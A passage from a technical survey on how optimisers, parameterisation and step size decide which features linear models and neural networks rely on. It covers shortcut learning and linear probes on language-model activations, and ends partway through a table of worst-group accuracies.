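| Learnability of a small direction | 0.06 | 0.095 |
| Error for a signal of variance 1 in a large direction | 0.03 | 0.90 |
| Error for a signal of variance 1 in a small direction | 1.48 | 0.90 |
| Error added by label noise of variance 1 | 0.67 | 0.11 |

Preconditioning barely helps the model learn the small directions, because 10 units of learnability are spread across so many of them. It helps there mostly by stopping the model from giving false weights to the large directions. Amari and colleagues prove that, in the limit of many features and cases, Σ⁻¹ gives the lowest error from label noise in a broad class of preconditioners. They conclude that it helps when the labels are noisy or the signal lies in small-variance directions, and that ordinary gradient descent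 is better when the labels are clean and the signal lies in large-variance directions.

Vaswani and colleagues show how to construct, for any exact fit, a quadratic norm that the fit minimises. Describing an optimiser by the norm it minimises is therefore informative about the algorithm only if we can name the norm before seeing the result.

### Steepest descent and mirror descent

Gradient descent, sign descent and coordinate descent are forms of steepest descent, which takes the step that lowers the loss fastest for its length in some chosen norm. Gradient descent uses the Euclidean norm, sign descent uses the largest absolute entry, and coordinate descent uses the sum of absolute entries. With one training case, each method moves along a single line and reaches the exact fit that is smallest in its own norm.

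Gunasekar and colleagues found a training set on which steepest descent in the 4/3-norm doesn't reach the smallest fit in that norm, even with infinitely small steps. The set has two cases, input (1, 1, 1) with label 1 and input (1, 2, 0) with label 10. The fit that steepest descent reaches also depends on the step size.

Steepest descent in the 4/3-norm can leave the path to the smallest fit because it cubes the entries of each gradient before adding the steps. Staying on that path would require adding the gradients first and then cubing the entries of the sum. For example, suppose the first gradient is (1, 1) and the second is (1, 0). Ignoring the overall length of each step, steepest descent gives (2, 1), while adding first gives (8, 1). With the Euclidean norm there is no cubing, so the order doesn't matter.

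Mirror descent does the operations in the right order. It uses a convex function ψ, the potential, and updates the slope of ψ at the weights instead of the weights themselves:

∇ψ(w_{t+1}) = ∇ψ(w_t) − α∇L(w_t)

The slopes add up to a combination of training inputs, and mirror descent converts that sum back into weights. Gunasekar and colleagues prove that if training starts where ψ is smallest and reaches an exact fit, that fit has the smallest ψ of all exact fits, whatever the step size. This also holds with stochastic gradients, and with momentum that acts on the slopes. If momentum acts on the weights instead, the limit can depend on the amount of momentum.

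The entropy potential, the sum of w log w − w over the weights, is smallest when every weight is 1. Mirror descent with this potential, starting from those weights, fits the 3-and-1 example with weights of about (2.86, 1.42), giving the features shares of 86% and 14%. *Never Saddle for Reparameterized Steepest Descent as Mirror Flow* (2026) notes that there is still no comparable general rule for steepest descent in regression.

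### Why the rule is simpler in classification

With separable classes and the exponential loss, the norm used in steepest descent does determine the solution. Gunasekar and colleagues prove that the method approaches the classifier with the largest margin relative to that norm, for any starting weights and any small enough step size.

The argument is short if the steps are tiny. Let γ be the largest margin that weights of norm 1 can give to every training case at once. Moving in the direction of those weights would raise every margin at a rate of at least γ, so it would lower the loss L at a rate of at least γL. Steepest descent lowers the loss at least as fast, by definition. After it travels a distance s, the loss is therefore at most e^(−γs) times its initial value, so every margin is at least γs minus a constant. The norm of the weights is at most s plus a constant. As s grows, the ratio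 of the smallest margin to the norm approaches γ, its largest possible value.

Those two constants contain all the information about the start of training. They become negligible in classification because the weights grow without bound, but in regression the weights move only a finite distance, so the constants can still affect the solution.

AdaGrad is an exception even in classification. It divides each gradient entry by the square root of the sum of its squared past values. Gunasekar and colleagues show that these sums stay finite, so the first steps permanently affect the size of later ones. The final direction can therefore depend on the starting point and the step size.

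### Adam and Muon

Adam keeps a running average of each gradient entry and another of its square, and divides the first average by the square root of the second. In the 3-and-1 example, the gradient's first entry is always three times its second, and the square is nine times as large, so the factor of three cancels in the division. Adam therefore changes both weights equally and ends at (2.5, 2.5), like sign descent. This assumes Adam is run without the small constant normally added to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero.

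Muon is a newer optimiser that some developers use to train large language models, and it treats a layer's weights as a matrix. In its ideal form, it takes the singular value decomposition of the averaged gradient and sets every nonzero singular value to 1, so that weak directions in the gradient move the weights as far as strong ones. This is steepest descent in the spectral norm, which is the largest singular value of a matrix. If the only training input is a matrix with 2 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the two diagonal entries contribute 80% and 20% of the prediction under gradient descent, and 67% and 33% under ideal Muon.

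Fan, Schmidt and Thrampoulidis proved in 2025 that, for linear classifiers with several separable classes, Adam maximises the margin relative to the largest weight and Muon maximises it relative to the spectral norm. *Flavors of Margin* (2024) had already extended the theory of steepest descent from linear models to homogeneous networks, where multiplying all the weights by a positive number c multiplies the output by a fixed power of c. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026) extends the theory to Adam and Muon with momentum, assuming that the step size decays and the direction of the weights converges. It shows only that the limiting direction satisfies the conditions for a local optimum of the margin, which is weaker than the linear result because a network can have many such points.

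These results leave out the small constant in Adam's divisor, which matters in the very long run. As a classifier's loss approaches zero, so do its gradients, until the constant is much larger than they are. Adam then divides every entry by nearly the same number, so it becomes ordinary gradient descent. Gronich and Vardi omit the constant because it is usually negligible throughout a real training run.

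*From Spectral to Frobenius* (Wu, Mansouri and Zhu, 2026) proves that a similar constant eventually turns Muon into gradient descent too. In practice, Muon avoids computing singular values by dividing the gradient by its norm plus this constant, ε, and then applying a polynomial five times to push the singular values towards 1. When the gradient is much smaller than ε, the singular values after division are close to zero, and the polynomial multiplies them all by the same factor. For linear classifiers with separable data, the weights therefore approach the Euclidean max-margin solution.

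The default ε is 10⁻⁷, so this change comes only after the gradient has become extremely small. The polynomial also has an effect before then. In the example with 2 and 1 on the diagonal, Wu and colleagues show that with ε = 0 the standard polynomial gives the first entry a weight between 5/9 and 3/4 of the second's, or a share of 53% to 60%. Practical Muon therefore favours the weaker direction even more than ideal Muon does. They also show how to keep the spectral bias permanently, for example by using a different polynomial and applying it more times as training goes on.

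### Small batches

Sign descent, unlike gradient descent, can reach a different solution with small batches than with the full dataset, because it takes the signs of each batch's gradient before adding up the batches. *The Implicit Bias of Steepest Descent with Mini-batch Stochastic Gradient* (Li, Tang and Zou, 2026) gives an example with two training cases in which small-batch sign descent never classifies both correctly.

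The inputs are (1, −0.5) from one class and (0.5, −1) from the other. Both have the sign pattern (1, −1), so if each batch contains one input, every step is a multiple of (1, −1). The classifier's weights are then (c, −c) for some number c, which gives both inputs the output 1.5c and puts them in the same class. If one batch contains both inputs, the gradient depends on their difference, (0.5, 0.5). The signs of this difference are (1, 1), and weights of (1, 1) separate the classes at once.

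Momentum reverses much of this effect by averaging the gradients of several batches before taking the signs. Li and colleagues prove that with enough momentum, the margin comes close to the best possible. Their guarantee is very conservative. With ten batches per pass through the data, it requires a momentum parameter above 0.999, but 0.99 was enough in their experiment with the same number of batches. They also prove that variance reduction, which corrects each batch's gradient using an occasional gradient over all the data, restores the full-batch solution exactly.

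Without such repairs, scale may stop mattering. Li and colleagues analyse data in which each class has its own feature and the examples differ in scale. With one example per batch, sign descent reaches a solution that depends only on how many examples each class has. A rare class can therefore end up with a small weight however large its feature is.

### An experiment with a coloured patch

If Adam gives small features more of the work, it should be less prone to relying on one easy feature. Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, in *The Rich and the Simple*, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, tested this with networks. They put a small coloured patch in the corner of MNIST digits, red for zeros and green for ones and twos, and trained a two-layer network to tell the two groups apart. For testing, they swapped the colours:

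| Optimiser | Accuracy with swapped colours | Agreement with a linear model's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Stochastic gradient descent | 66.6% | 95.5% |
| Adam | 86% | 84% |

The network trained with stochastic gradient descent behaved almost like a linear model, while the one trained with Adam relied more on the shape of the digit.

Their theory suggests why, using two-dimensional data in which one class forms a single cluster and the other forms two, one above and one below. The horizontal coordinate separates the classes fairly well, but the best boundary is bent and uses both coordinates. Under gradient descent, all the hidden units of a two-layer ReLU network turn towards the horizontal axis, so the boundary is a straight line. The vertical part of the units' gradients is small but not zero, and sign descent makes it as large as the horizontal part. Some units then point diagonally,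 which bends the boundary. The proof covers Adam without momentum, unlimited data and a simplified loss.

Networks trained with Adam still rely on shortcuts. In another test, each image had a digit at the top, which matched the label 95% of the time, and a car or truck at the bottom, which always matched it. A ResNet-18's accuracy on the worst group of test images was 0.8% with stochastic gradient descent and 14.2% with Adam. Vasudeva and colleagues also caution that richer features aren't always better. In these tests, the unreliable feature was also the easy one.

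### Writing each weight as a product

Changing the parameterisation can also change the outcome, even with the same optimiser. For example, we can replace each weight wᵢ with uᵢ² − vᵢ² and train the u's and v's by gradient descent. This model, called a diagonal linear network, can represent the same functions as the original. But the gradient for uᵢ is now proportional to uᵢ, so weights grow faster as they get larger.

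Let every uᵢ² and vᵢ² start at the same value δ, so that all the weights start at zero. With one training case and very small steps, solving the equations for uᵢ and vᵢ gives

wᵢ = 2δ sinh(s xᵢ)

where sinh(z) is (e^z − e^(−z))/2 and the number s increases until the output matches the label. If δ is large, a small s is enough. For small z, sinh(z) is close to z, so the weights are proportional to the feature values, as with ordinary gradient descent. If δ is tiny, s has to be large, and the weight then grows exponentially with the feature's value. The largest feature takes over.

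The table gives the small feature's share in the 3-and-1 example, with an extra column for weights of the form uᵢ³ − vᵢ³, where uᵢ³ and vᵢ³ start at δ:

| Starting value δ | Share with squares | Share with cubes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 8.3% | 7.1% |
| 0.01 | 0.68% | 0.23% |
| 0.0001 | 0.032% | 0.0028% |

Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020) analyse these networks for any number of training cases and any depth in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*. With a large starting scale, training leads to the fit with the smallest Euclidean norm, which is the kernel regime. As the starting scale shrinks to zero, training leads to the fit with the smallest sum of absolute weights, which they call the rich regime. Widening the network has a similar effect to increasing the starting scale. According to *Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification* (2020), a width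 of k is equivalent to multiplying the starting scale by √k.

The shape of the initialisation also matters. In *On the Implicit Bias of Initialization Shape* (2021), each weight comes from products of two factors, and the bias depends on the sum of the squares of the factors' initial values. Factors of 0.1 and 0.1 have the same product as factors of 10 and 0.001, but the second pair has a sum of squares 5,000 times as large and behaves much more like ordinary gradient descent. Initialisation matters less in classification, because a diagonal network reaches the rich regime from any starting scale if training continues for long enough.

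Depth alone doesn't produce sparsity. Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues show in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Linear Convolutional Networks* that a fully connected linear classifier approaches the Euclidean max-margin solution at any depth. A fully connected layer can undo any rotation of the inputs, so the network doesn't favour particular coordinates. A convolutional network, which applies the same filter at every position of the input, instead favours solutions made up of a few frequencies, and adding layers strengthens this preference. A diagonal network favours solutions that use few of the original features, so it and a convolutional network would ignore different parts of the same data.

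### Large steps

In a diagonal network, unlike an ordinary linear model, the curvature of the loss varies from one exact fit to another. Gradient descent with step size η can generally settle only where the largest curvature, called the sharpness, is at most 2/η.

*Conflicting Biases at the Edge of Stability* (2025) analyses the simplest case, with one training example and weights wᵢ = uᵢ². At an exact fit, the sharpness is four times the sum of each feature's value times its contribution to the output. In the 3-and-1 example, it is 120 if the large feature supplies the whole output of 10 and 40 if the small feature does. The step size therefore limits the share of the large feature:

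| Step size | Highest sharpness at which training can settle | Largest possible share of the large feature |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0167 | 120 | 100% |
| 0.02 | 100 | 75% |
| 0.025 | 80 | 50% |
| 0.05 | 40 | 0% |

A tiny initialisation pushes the model to use only the largest feature, while large steps push it towards the smallest one. The limit only restricts where training can settle, and with steps this large, training may not settle at all.

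The same paper reports a similar conflict in real networks. Below a critical step size, networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10 images ended with nearly the same norm and sharpness. Above it, larger steps gave flatter solutions with larger weights. In several experiments the test error was lowest at an intermediate step size, but a network trained on CIFAR-10 with the squared loss didn't show this pattern.

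## Does the theory predict what neural networks and language models ignore?

The theory predicts well which of two features a linear classifier will follow when it is trained on a language model's internal activations. It is less reliable for whole networks. A very wide network can behave like a linear model, but one that takes features computed by the network as its inputs, so predictions based on the variances of the raw inputs can be wrong. Networks can also learn new features during training, and they often represent features internally that barely affect their output.

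### A wide network as a linear model in fixed features

Write f(x; θ) for a network's output on the input x when its weights are θ, and θ₀ for the weights at the start of training. If training changes the weights only a little, then

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)ᵀ(θ − θ₀)

The gradient ∇f(x; θ₀) measures how much the output on x changes with each weight. It can depend on x in a complicated way, but it is evaluated at the starting weights θ₀, so it stays fixed during training. The network is then a linear model whose features are the entries of this gradient and whose weights are the changes θ − θ₀. This is the kernel regime, and very wide networks can stay in it because they have so many weights that each has to move only slightly. The dot product of two inputs' gradients, called the neural tangent kernel, replaces the dot product of the inputs. Hermann and colleagues' theorem on large features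 and Lim and colleagues' analysis of shortcuts are both based on this kernel.

The results for linear models also apply to the network. With the squared loss, gradient descent ends at the smallest change in the weights that corrects the network's initial errors, and it favours directions in which the gradient features vary most.

Those directions can differ from what the raw inputs suggest. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, approximate the kernel of a two-layer ReLU network, for inputs of length 1, by

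0.16 + 0.5u + 0.24u²

where u is the dot product of the two inputs. Suppose each input has 100 coordinates, each equally likely to be 0.1 or −0.1. All the coordinates have the same variance. Multiplying out the kernel shows that a rule based on the sign of one coordinate has a variance of 0.005 in the gradient features. A rule based on whether two coordinates have opposite signs, known as XOR, has a variance of about 0.000048, roughly a hundredth as much. With 1,000 training cases, the formula for learnability gives 0.96 for the single coordinate and 0.18 for XOR. A linear model in the raw coordinates couldn't represent XOR at all.

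Li and colleagues also prove that the kernel's leading directions stay close to those of the raw data if the dot products between different inputs are small. The guarantee is weak for similar inputs. With 10,000 images whose most similar pair has a dot product of 0.9, the bound is informative only if the gap between the leading eigenvalues and the rest exceeds 39% of the sum of all the eigenvalues.

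### Colour and shape in handwritten digits

Li and colleagues tested whether networks learn large-variance features first by training them to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9. They coloured the digits red or green so that colour matched the label in 90% of the training images. The difference between the average red image and the average green one accounted for 25.4% of the pixel variance, while the difference between the average images of the two digit classes accounted for 16.6%.

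This comparison greatly understates how much more of the variance colour accounts for than shape does. Each class is mostly one colour, so the average images of the two classes differ in colour as well as shape. Even if the average shapes were identical, the classes would account for 0.8² × 25.4% = 16.3% of the variance because of colour. If colour and shape change the pixels in perpendicular directions, the shape difference between the classes accounts for only about 0.6% of the variance.

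As the theory predicts, the network learned colour quickly, and the digit class became dominant only later. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves that spurious features have a similar early advantage in the kernel regime when the data consist of a few strong directions and background noise.

Adding random noise to the pixels made the network rely more on colour, although the noise contained no information about the label. Li and colleagues explain this with a result about noisy matrices. Let β be the strength of a feature's direction in the matrix of dot products between training cases, and σ the strength of the noise. If β is no larger than σ, the noise hides the direction almost completely. If β is larger, the squared overlap between the true direction and the one in the noisy data is

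1 − σ²/β²

The overlap is 17% when β is 1.1σ, 75% when β is 2σ and 99% when β is 10σ. The same noise can therefore hide a small-variance feature while barely affecting a large-variance one.

The effect of batch size fits the linear theory less well. In a linear model with the squared loss, batch size doesn't affect which exact fit training reaches. But in the neural network, the gradients for different images still grouped by colour after training on all the data at every step, and by digit class after training with batches of 128. Li and colleagues explain the difference with a model from game theory, which assumes that the network has separate parts for colour and shape. But small batches also mean many more updates per pass through the data, so longer training could explain some of the difference. Test accuracy on images like the training data was 97.1% with full batches and 98.1% with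 small ones. Colour alone would give 90%, so both networks must also have used shape.

### How close ReLU networks come to the minimum-norm solution

The kernel approximation fails once the gradients change during training, as can happen with a ReLU unit. When the unit outputs zero on a training example, its gradient is also zero, so that example doesn't affect the unit's weights. The set of such examples changes as the weights change, so the unit behaves like a linear model whose training set keeps changing.

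*How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* works out where gradient descent ends up for networks with one or two ReLU units and the squared loss. Earlier researchers had shown that it reaches the minimum-norm solution if the training inputs are exactly perpendicular, and that no general rule holds for arbitrary inputs. Three training examples with three features are enough for a counterexample.

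The 2026 result covers random inputs with so many dimensions that they are nearly perpendicular. A unit that adds to the output soon stops responding to the cases with negative labels, and from then on its training is ordinary linear regression on the positive ones. If the network has a second unit that subtracts from the output, that unit fits the negative cases in the same way. When both signs are common and the labels are of similar size, each unit's distance from the minimum-norm solution is, up to constant factors,

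√(n/T)

where n is the number of training examples and T is the total variance of the inputs.

This distance shrinks as T grows, but so does the norm of the minimum-norm solution. Each input has a squared length of about T, so fitting n labels of size 1 with nearly perpendicular inputs also requires weights with a norm of about √(n/T). The distance therefore remains a roughly constant fraction of the solution's norm. The two sets of weights become close in absolute terms, but the theorem doesn't show that they give each feature nearly the same share.

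The conditions also rule out data with one dominant feature. No direction may have more than about 1/n^1.5 of the total variance, which is one part in 31,600 for 1,000 examples. A linear model trained on 1,000 examples that meet this limit would have a learnability of at most about 3% in any direction. The proof also requires every unit to respond to every training example at the start of training. With ordinary random initialization, a single unit may never respond to some examples that it should fit, and training can then get stuck.

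### A shortcut that holds back XOR

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) gives a stronger result for networks that learn features. The inputs have d coordinates, each 1 or −1. The label follows the XOR rule, so it is 1 if the first two coordinates differ and −1 if they are equal. The third coordinate is a shortcut that matches the label except in a fraction λ of cases. All the coordinates have the same variance, so any preference for the shortcut must come from its simpler form.

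They train both layers of a two-layer ReLU network with the logistic loss, starting from small weights. Every step uses a fresh batch, so the network can't memorise the exceptions. Early on, the weights for both features grow by a similar percentage per step, but the shortcut weights also get a steady push because a single coordinate correlates with the label. The corresponding push on the XOR weights is smaller by a factor of about √d, ignoring logarithms. The shortcut weights therefore outgrow the XOR weights exponentially fast.

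Once the shortcut gives most cases a large margin, the XOR weights grow more slowly, by a factor exponential in that margin, an effect that resembles gradient starvation. Here the proof follows the training of a nonlinear network from start to finish. After about as many steps as the network would need to learn XOR without the shortcut, it classifies nearly every case correctly when the shortcut agrees with the label and nearly every case incorrectly when it doesn't.

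The theorem requires λ to shrink faster than 1/log d as the number of coordinates grows. With a fixed share of exceptions, the shortcut's margin stops growing at log((1 − λ)/λ), and the exceptions keep pushing the network towards XOR. LaBonte and Muthukumar derive the time that XOR takes to overtake the shortcut in an idealised model of one unit. Here are the values when the XOR weight starts at 0.001:

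| Share of exceptions, λ | Margin at which the shortcut stops growing | Growth rate of the XOR weight | Training time until XOR overtakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 | 0.40 | 18 |
| 1% | 4.6 | 0.091 | 84 |
| 0.1% | 6.9 | 0.014 | 570 |

With a hundredth as many exceptions, the XOR weight takes about 30 times as long to catch up. In simulations of the full network with enough exceptions, several units learned XOR after about 500 steps, and the network eventually classified both groups correctly.

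### Parity rules in plain networks and Transformers

Parity rules, which extend XOR to more bits, make simplicity easier to vary. *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) compares multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are networks of fully connected layers, with small Transformers, the architecture behind most language models. Each feature is a string of d bits whose value depends on whether the number of ones in a hidden half of the string is odd. A longer string makes the feature less available without changing the scale of any bit. Random errors in the labels make the feature less predictive.

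These experiments show how much a network can gain from learning its own features. With 80,000 examples, an MLP reliably learned the parity of 11 hidden bits in 22-bit strings, out of 705,432 possible sets of 11 bits. A kernel that treats all the bits alike would have to divide a total learnability of at most 80,000 equally among these parities, so it could recover at most 11% of the signal.

The two architectures ignored different features. Transformers performed better with noisy labels, while MLPs performed better with long strings. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of architecture, because the Transformers had about 35 times as many weights as MLPs of the same nominal width, and the training settings also differed.

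More data sometimes made the Transformers worse. With 10,000 training steps and strings of 18 bits, a Transformer classified 75.7% of test cases correctly after training on 8,000 examples, but only 50.1% after training on 80,000, when it hadn't fitted even its training data. With 100,000 steps, it learned the rule perfectly from the 80,000 examples.

Paren also made features compete. In one data set, five short strings each predicted the label 60% of the time, and a sixth, longer string always predicted it. After training on 8,000 examples, MLPs and Transformers both fitted about 99.9% of their training data, but they usually failed to use the sixth string once it had 10 or more bits. If the short strings' errors are independent, a majority vote among them is right only about 68% of the time, so the networks must have memorised many of the remaining cases, much like the large classifiers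 that Sagawa and colleagues studied. With fresh examples at every step, the MLPs improved, while the Transformers often did worse. In a separate test with only two competing features, both architectures learned to use the better one when given at least 80,000 examples.

### Thirty-seven text features in competition

Language models already have features from earlier training, so the question is which of these a new classifier will use. The 2026 feature-strength experiment, which included the earlier test with Spanish code and English prose, pitted 37 such features against each other, ranging from language, capital letters and a planted random string to tone, lying and sycophancy.

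The experimenters built passages with all four combinations of values for each of the 663 pairs of features where this was possible. They trained a classifier on two combinations in which the features agreed perfectly, such as Spanish code and English prose, then tested it on the other two, English code and Spanish prose. They repeated this with the training and test combinations swapped, for a total of 1,326 contests on the language model Qwen3-1.7B.

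The experimenters compared two main kinds of classifier: fine-tuned models, in which training adjusted the whole model, and linear probes, which were trained on an unchanged model's activations, averaged over all the tokens in a passage. They measured each contest by the natural logarithm of the odds that the classifier gave to one class, in units called nats. A lead of 10 nats means odds of about 22,000 to 1.

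One number per feature, its strength, turned out to predict most of the results. The difference between two features' strengths predicts by how much the classifier will favour one over the other, much as chess ratings predict the results of games. To test the strengths, the experimenters left out one pair at a time, fitted the strengths to the rest and predicted the missing result:

| | Linear probe | Fine-tuning |
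|---|---|---|
| Held-out pairs with the winner predicted correctly | 96.5% | 92.4% |
| Triples with a consistent order (if A beats B and B beats C, A beats C) | 99.7% | 98.4% |
| Rank correlation with strengths in four other models | 0.98–0.99 | 0.82–0.92 |

Language and "leetspeak", which replaces letters with digits, were among the strongest features. Lying, harmfulness, sycophancy and references to being an AI were among the weakest. This was largely still true in the much larger Qwen3.6-27B, although harmfulness was relatively stronger there. These results add to the earlier worry about sycophancy classifiers, since a classifier would rely on most features that accompany sycophancy in the training data more than on sycophancy itself. The features that were strong here also tended to be strong in preference training.

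### Why the probe result fits the linear theory

For probes, a feature's strength depended mostly on how far it moved the averaged activations. The minimum-norm sharing rule predicts this. Suppose a passage's activations are a baseline, plus or minus a vector u for the first feature, plus or minus a vector v for the second. In training the signs always agree, so the two classes lie at the baseline plus (u + v) and the baseline minus (u + v). A probe with a strong ridge penalty then has weights proportional to u + v. On a test passage where the signs disagree, its output is proportional to

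(u + v)ᵀ(u − v) = ‖u‖² − ‖v‖²

The probe follows whichever feature moves the activations further, and the result is the difference between two numbers, one for each feature. If u and v are perpendicular and have lengths 3 and 1, their shares in training are 90% and 10%, as in the 3-and-1 example.

Training on the opposite arrangement gives weights proportional to u − v, and the test output is again ‖u‖² − ‖v‖², so the arrangement should make no difference to a probe. In the experiment, it almost never did. With a weak penalty, the probe would instead fit its training labels closely, which divides the output by ‖u + v‖² and keeps it from growing indefinitely. That may be why the measured differences between features levelled off slightly when one feature was much stronger than the other.

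*Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) derives the same preference for high-variance directions in probes on real activations, which have noise in many directions. In both max-margin probes and probes with a ridge penalty, a direction with less variance needs a larger weight to contribute the same amount to the output, as with scaled copies of one signal.

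The variance that matters here is in the activations, not in the text. Spanish changes nearly every token, so it shifts the average activation a lot, just as many small copies of a signal act like one large feature. A lie may be obvious to a reader and still shift the average very little. Making the weaker feature more intense in the text, for instance by turning every sentence into an outrageous lie, moved the probe towards that feature by only 0.22 nats on average, compared with leads of 5 to 20 nats in decisive contests. These edits reversed one of the 663 probe contests.

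### Where fine-tuning departs from it

Averaged activations predicted fine-tuning strength much less well than activations at the final token, where the model is about to answer (rank correlations of 0.63 and 0.85). Planted strings and other fixed markers were often much stronger than their effect on the averaged activations would suggest. Attention may explain this, because it can carry information from one distinctive token straight to the answer, while averaging over a passage dilutes that information. In the kernel regime, fine-tuning would depend on how much a feature changes the gradients with respect to all the weights, which may differ from how much it changes the activations.

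Fine-tuning was also less regular in ways that a single strength per feature can't capture. The model used mood after training on confident, happy passages against hedged, sad ones, but used confidence after training on confident, sad passages against hedged, happy ones. When two features had similar strengths, about 40% of fine-tuning runs produced a model that gave nearly every passage the same label and used neither feature. More intense text had a larger effect than it did on probes, averaging 3.7 nats, and reversed 58% of the near-ties.

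AI tools ran most of the study's experiments, and nobody reviewed the code in detail. The author thinks it more likely than not that at least one conclusion is wrong, but gives the overall story about an 80% chance of being right. The author worries most that the passages differed in ways nobody intended, because language models wrote and labelled them and the author only spot-checked them. Passage length, topic and layout are unlikely to explain the results, since they predicted the winner only 50% to 53% of the time.

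The probe result has more support than the fine-tuning result because it agrees with an independent calculation and barely changes across models. But the linear theory makes its clearest prediction when two features are perfectly correlated. In ordinary data, features have exceptions and differ in how well they predict the label, so their size in the activations would not by itself determine the outcome.

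### Represented but unused

A network can represent a feature that has little effect on its output. To look for such features, researchers retrain only the last layer of a trained network, using data in which the spurious correlation no longer holds. The last layer is a linear model in the features that the rest of the network computes. If the retrained layer can predict the core feature, the network already represented it. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* applies this test to image and text classifiers.

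Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, ran the test throughout training, on tasks where the shortcut was a simple rule, such as a parity, and a more complex rule determined the label. They say earlier experiments showed that ordinary training learns the core feature internally as long as the spurious correlation isn't perfect. In their own networks, separate groups of hidden units learned the shortcut and the core feature. A simpler shortcut or a stronger correlation delayed learning of the core feature. But with unlimited fresh data, a network eventually fitted the core rule perfectly, even when the shortcut agreed with that rule 99% of the time.

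The network also kept the shortcut after it had learned the core feature, and the last layer's weights on the shortcut units stayed stable. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations, the units with large XOR weights likewise had small shortcut weights, and vice versa. Li and colleagues retrained the last layer of the network trained on coloured digits, once for digit class and once for colour, with a penalty that favoured few nonzero weights. Of the 32 units in the last hidden layer, three carried the digit class and a fourth carried colour.

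In many cases, a network that ignores the core feature has still learned it, but its last layer gives the feature too little weight compared with the shortcut. These findings conflict with the simplest reading of the theory, in which a network ignores a feature because it failed to learn it. The linear theory can still apply to the last layer, but only using the variances of the learned features, which training has changed.

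But a feature can be readable from a network that did not learn it for the task. *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (2026) describes a network trained to classify pictures of clothing in ten random colours. Colour was unrelated to the labels, but a linear probe could read it from the activations, probably because colour is easy to extract from the pixels. The paper also tests probes on "centroids", which depend on how the network's output responds to its input. Colour was readable from these only to the extent that it mattered for the labels. Reading a complex parity from the last hidden layer is stronger evidence of learning, since no linear probe could compute that rule from the raw bits.

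## What makes a model use a feature it would otherwise ignore?

The most dependable way to make a model use an ignored feature is to add training examples in which that feature and the one the model relies on predict different outputs, because these examples change which weights fit the data. Rescaling the inputs, changing the loss or switching to another optimiser can also help, but each works only on some kinds of data. If a neural network already represents the feature, retraining only its last layer may be enough.

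### Rescaling the inputs

Standardising divides each feature by its standard deviation, which gives the two features in the 3-and-1 example equal shares. Whitening gives every principal direction a variance of 1, but it doesn't change the shares of exact copies, because they vary along only one direction. If two features are correlated but not copies, whitening also removes the correlation between them, which standardising doesn't do.

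In the earlier example, the core feature has variance 1, and the spurious feature has standard deviation 3 and a correlation of 0.9 with the core feature. With a ridge penalty of 0.5 and unlimited data, the spurious feature contributes 1.83 times as much as the core feature. Standardising lowers this ratio to 0.65, and whitening lowers it to zero. After whitening, the penalty shrinks every direction by the same factor, so the weights are those of the unpenalised fit divided by 1.5. The unpenalised fit gives the spurious feature no weight, so the penalised fit gives it none either.

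The cost appears when data are scarce. Suppose there are 100 examples, no penalty, and 5,000 irrelevant features with a variance of 0.01 each. Rescaling raises each of these variances to 1, which raises the effective ridge from 0.5 to about 49. The formulas for learnability then give these squared errors:

| Inputs | Penalty, unlimited data: cases like the training data | Penalty, unlimited data: features become independent | 100 examples: cases like the training data | 100 examples: features become independent |
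|---|---|---|---|---|
| As measured | 0.09 | 0.80 | 0.09 | 0.80 |
| Standardised | 0.08 | 0.37 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Whitened | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

With 100 examples, the whitened model no longer relies on the spurious feature, but it recovers only 2% of the core feature. As with preconditioning, whitening changes the minimum-norm fit only if it uses the covariance matrix of all possible cases, not just of the 100 training cases. One could estimate that matrix from unlabelled inputs.

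Whitening is therefore most attractive when there are many inputs and few directions of pure noise. Holstege and colleagues report that it makes linear probes more robust to spurious correlations. Someone who knows which feature the model should use can also scale up that feature alone. In the 3-and-1 example, multiplying the second feature by 9 raises its share to 90%. But this requires a column or direction to multiply, which is rarely available for a property such as sycophancy.

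### Asking for equal margins

The logistic loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so a classifier can use a shortcut to give most cases a large margin and fit the exceptions separately. Puli and colleagues propose margin control, which uses losses that fall until the margin reaches a threshold and then rise.

Some losses are lowest at a finite margin. One equals the logistic loss up to a margin u and, for any larger margin m, equals the logistic loss at 2u − m, so it is lowest at u. Spectral decoupling adds a penalty of λ times the squared output to the logistic loss. With λ = 0.1, the loss on each case is lowest at a margin of about 1.18. The squared loss on labels of 1 and −1 equals (m − 1)², so it is lowest at a margin of 1.

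By the uniform-margin theorem mentioned earlier, a classifier with equal margins on all training examples can't use the shortcut in the experiment with 300 weights and 1,000 examples. If a set of weights gives every example the same margin b, subtracting the weights that put b on the core feature and zero on everything else leaves weights that output zero on every training example. Because the inputs contain random noise, only zero weights can do that, provided that at least one example breaks the shortcut.

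The theorem doesn't extend to models with more weights than examples, where many different weight vectors can give equal margins. Among these, gradient descent from zero again reaches the one with the smallest norm. If features are exact copies of a signal, the weight is divided among them in the same way with margin control as without it.

Puli and colleagues nevertheless tested margin control on large networks, which they also trained with weight decay. They used CelebA, Waterbirds and CivilComments, a set of online comments in which toxicity correlates with mentions of certain demographic groups. They compared it with two methods that train one model to find the examples that break the shortcut and then a second model that corrects for them. The table gives accuracy on the worst group. The first number is for settings chosen with group labels on the validation data, and the second is for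 settings chosen without them:

| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.8% / 57.5% | 70.8% / 69.1% | 60.1% / 60.7% |
| Just Train Twice | 75.2% / 53.3% | 71.7% / 71.7% | 69.9% / 53.4% |
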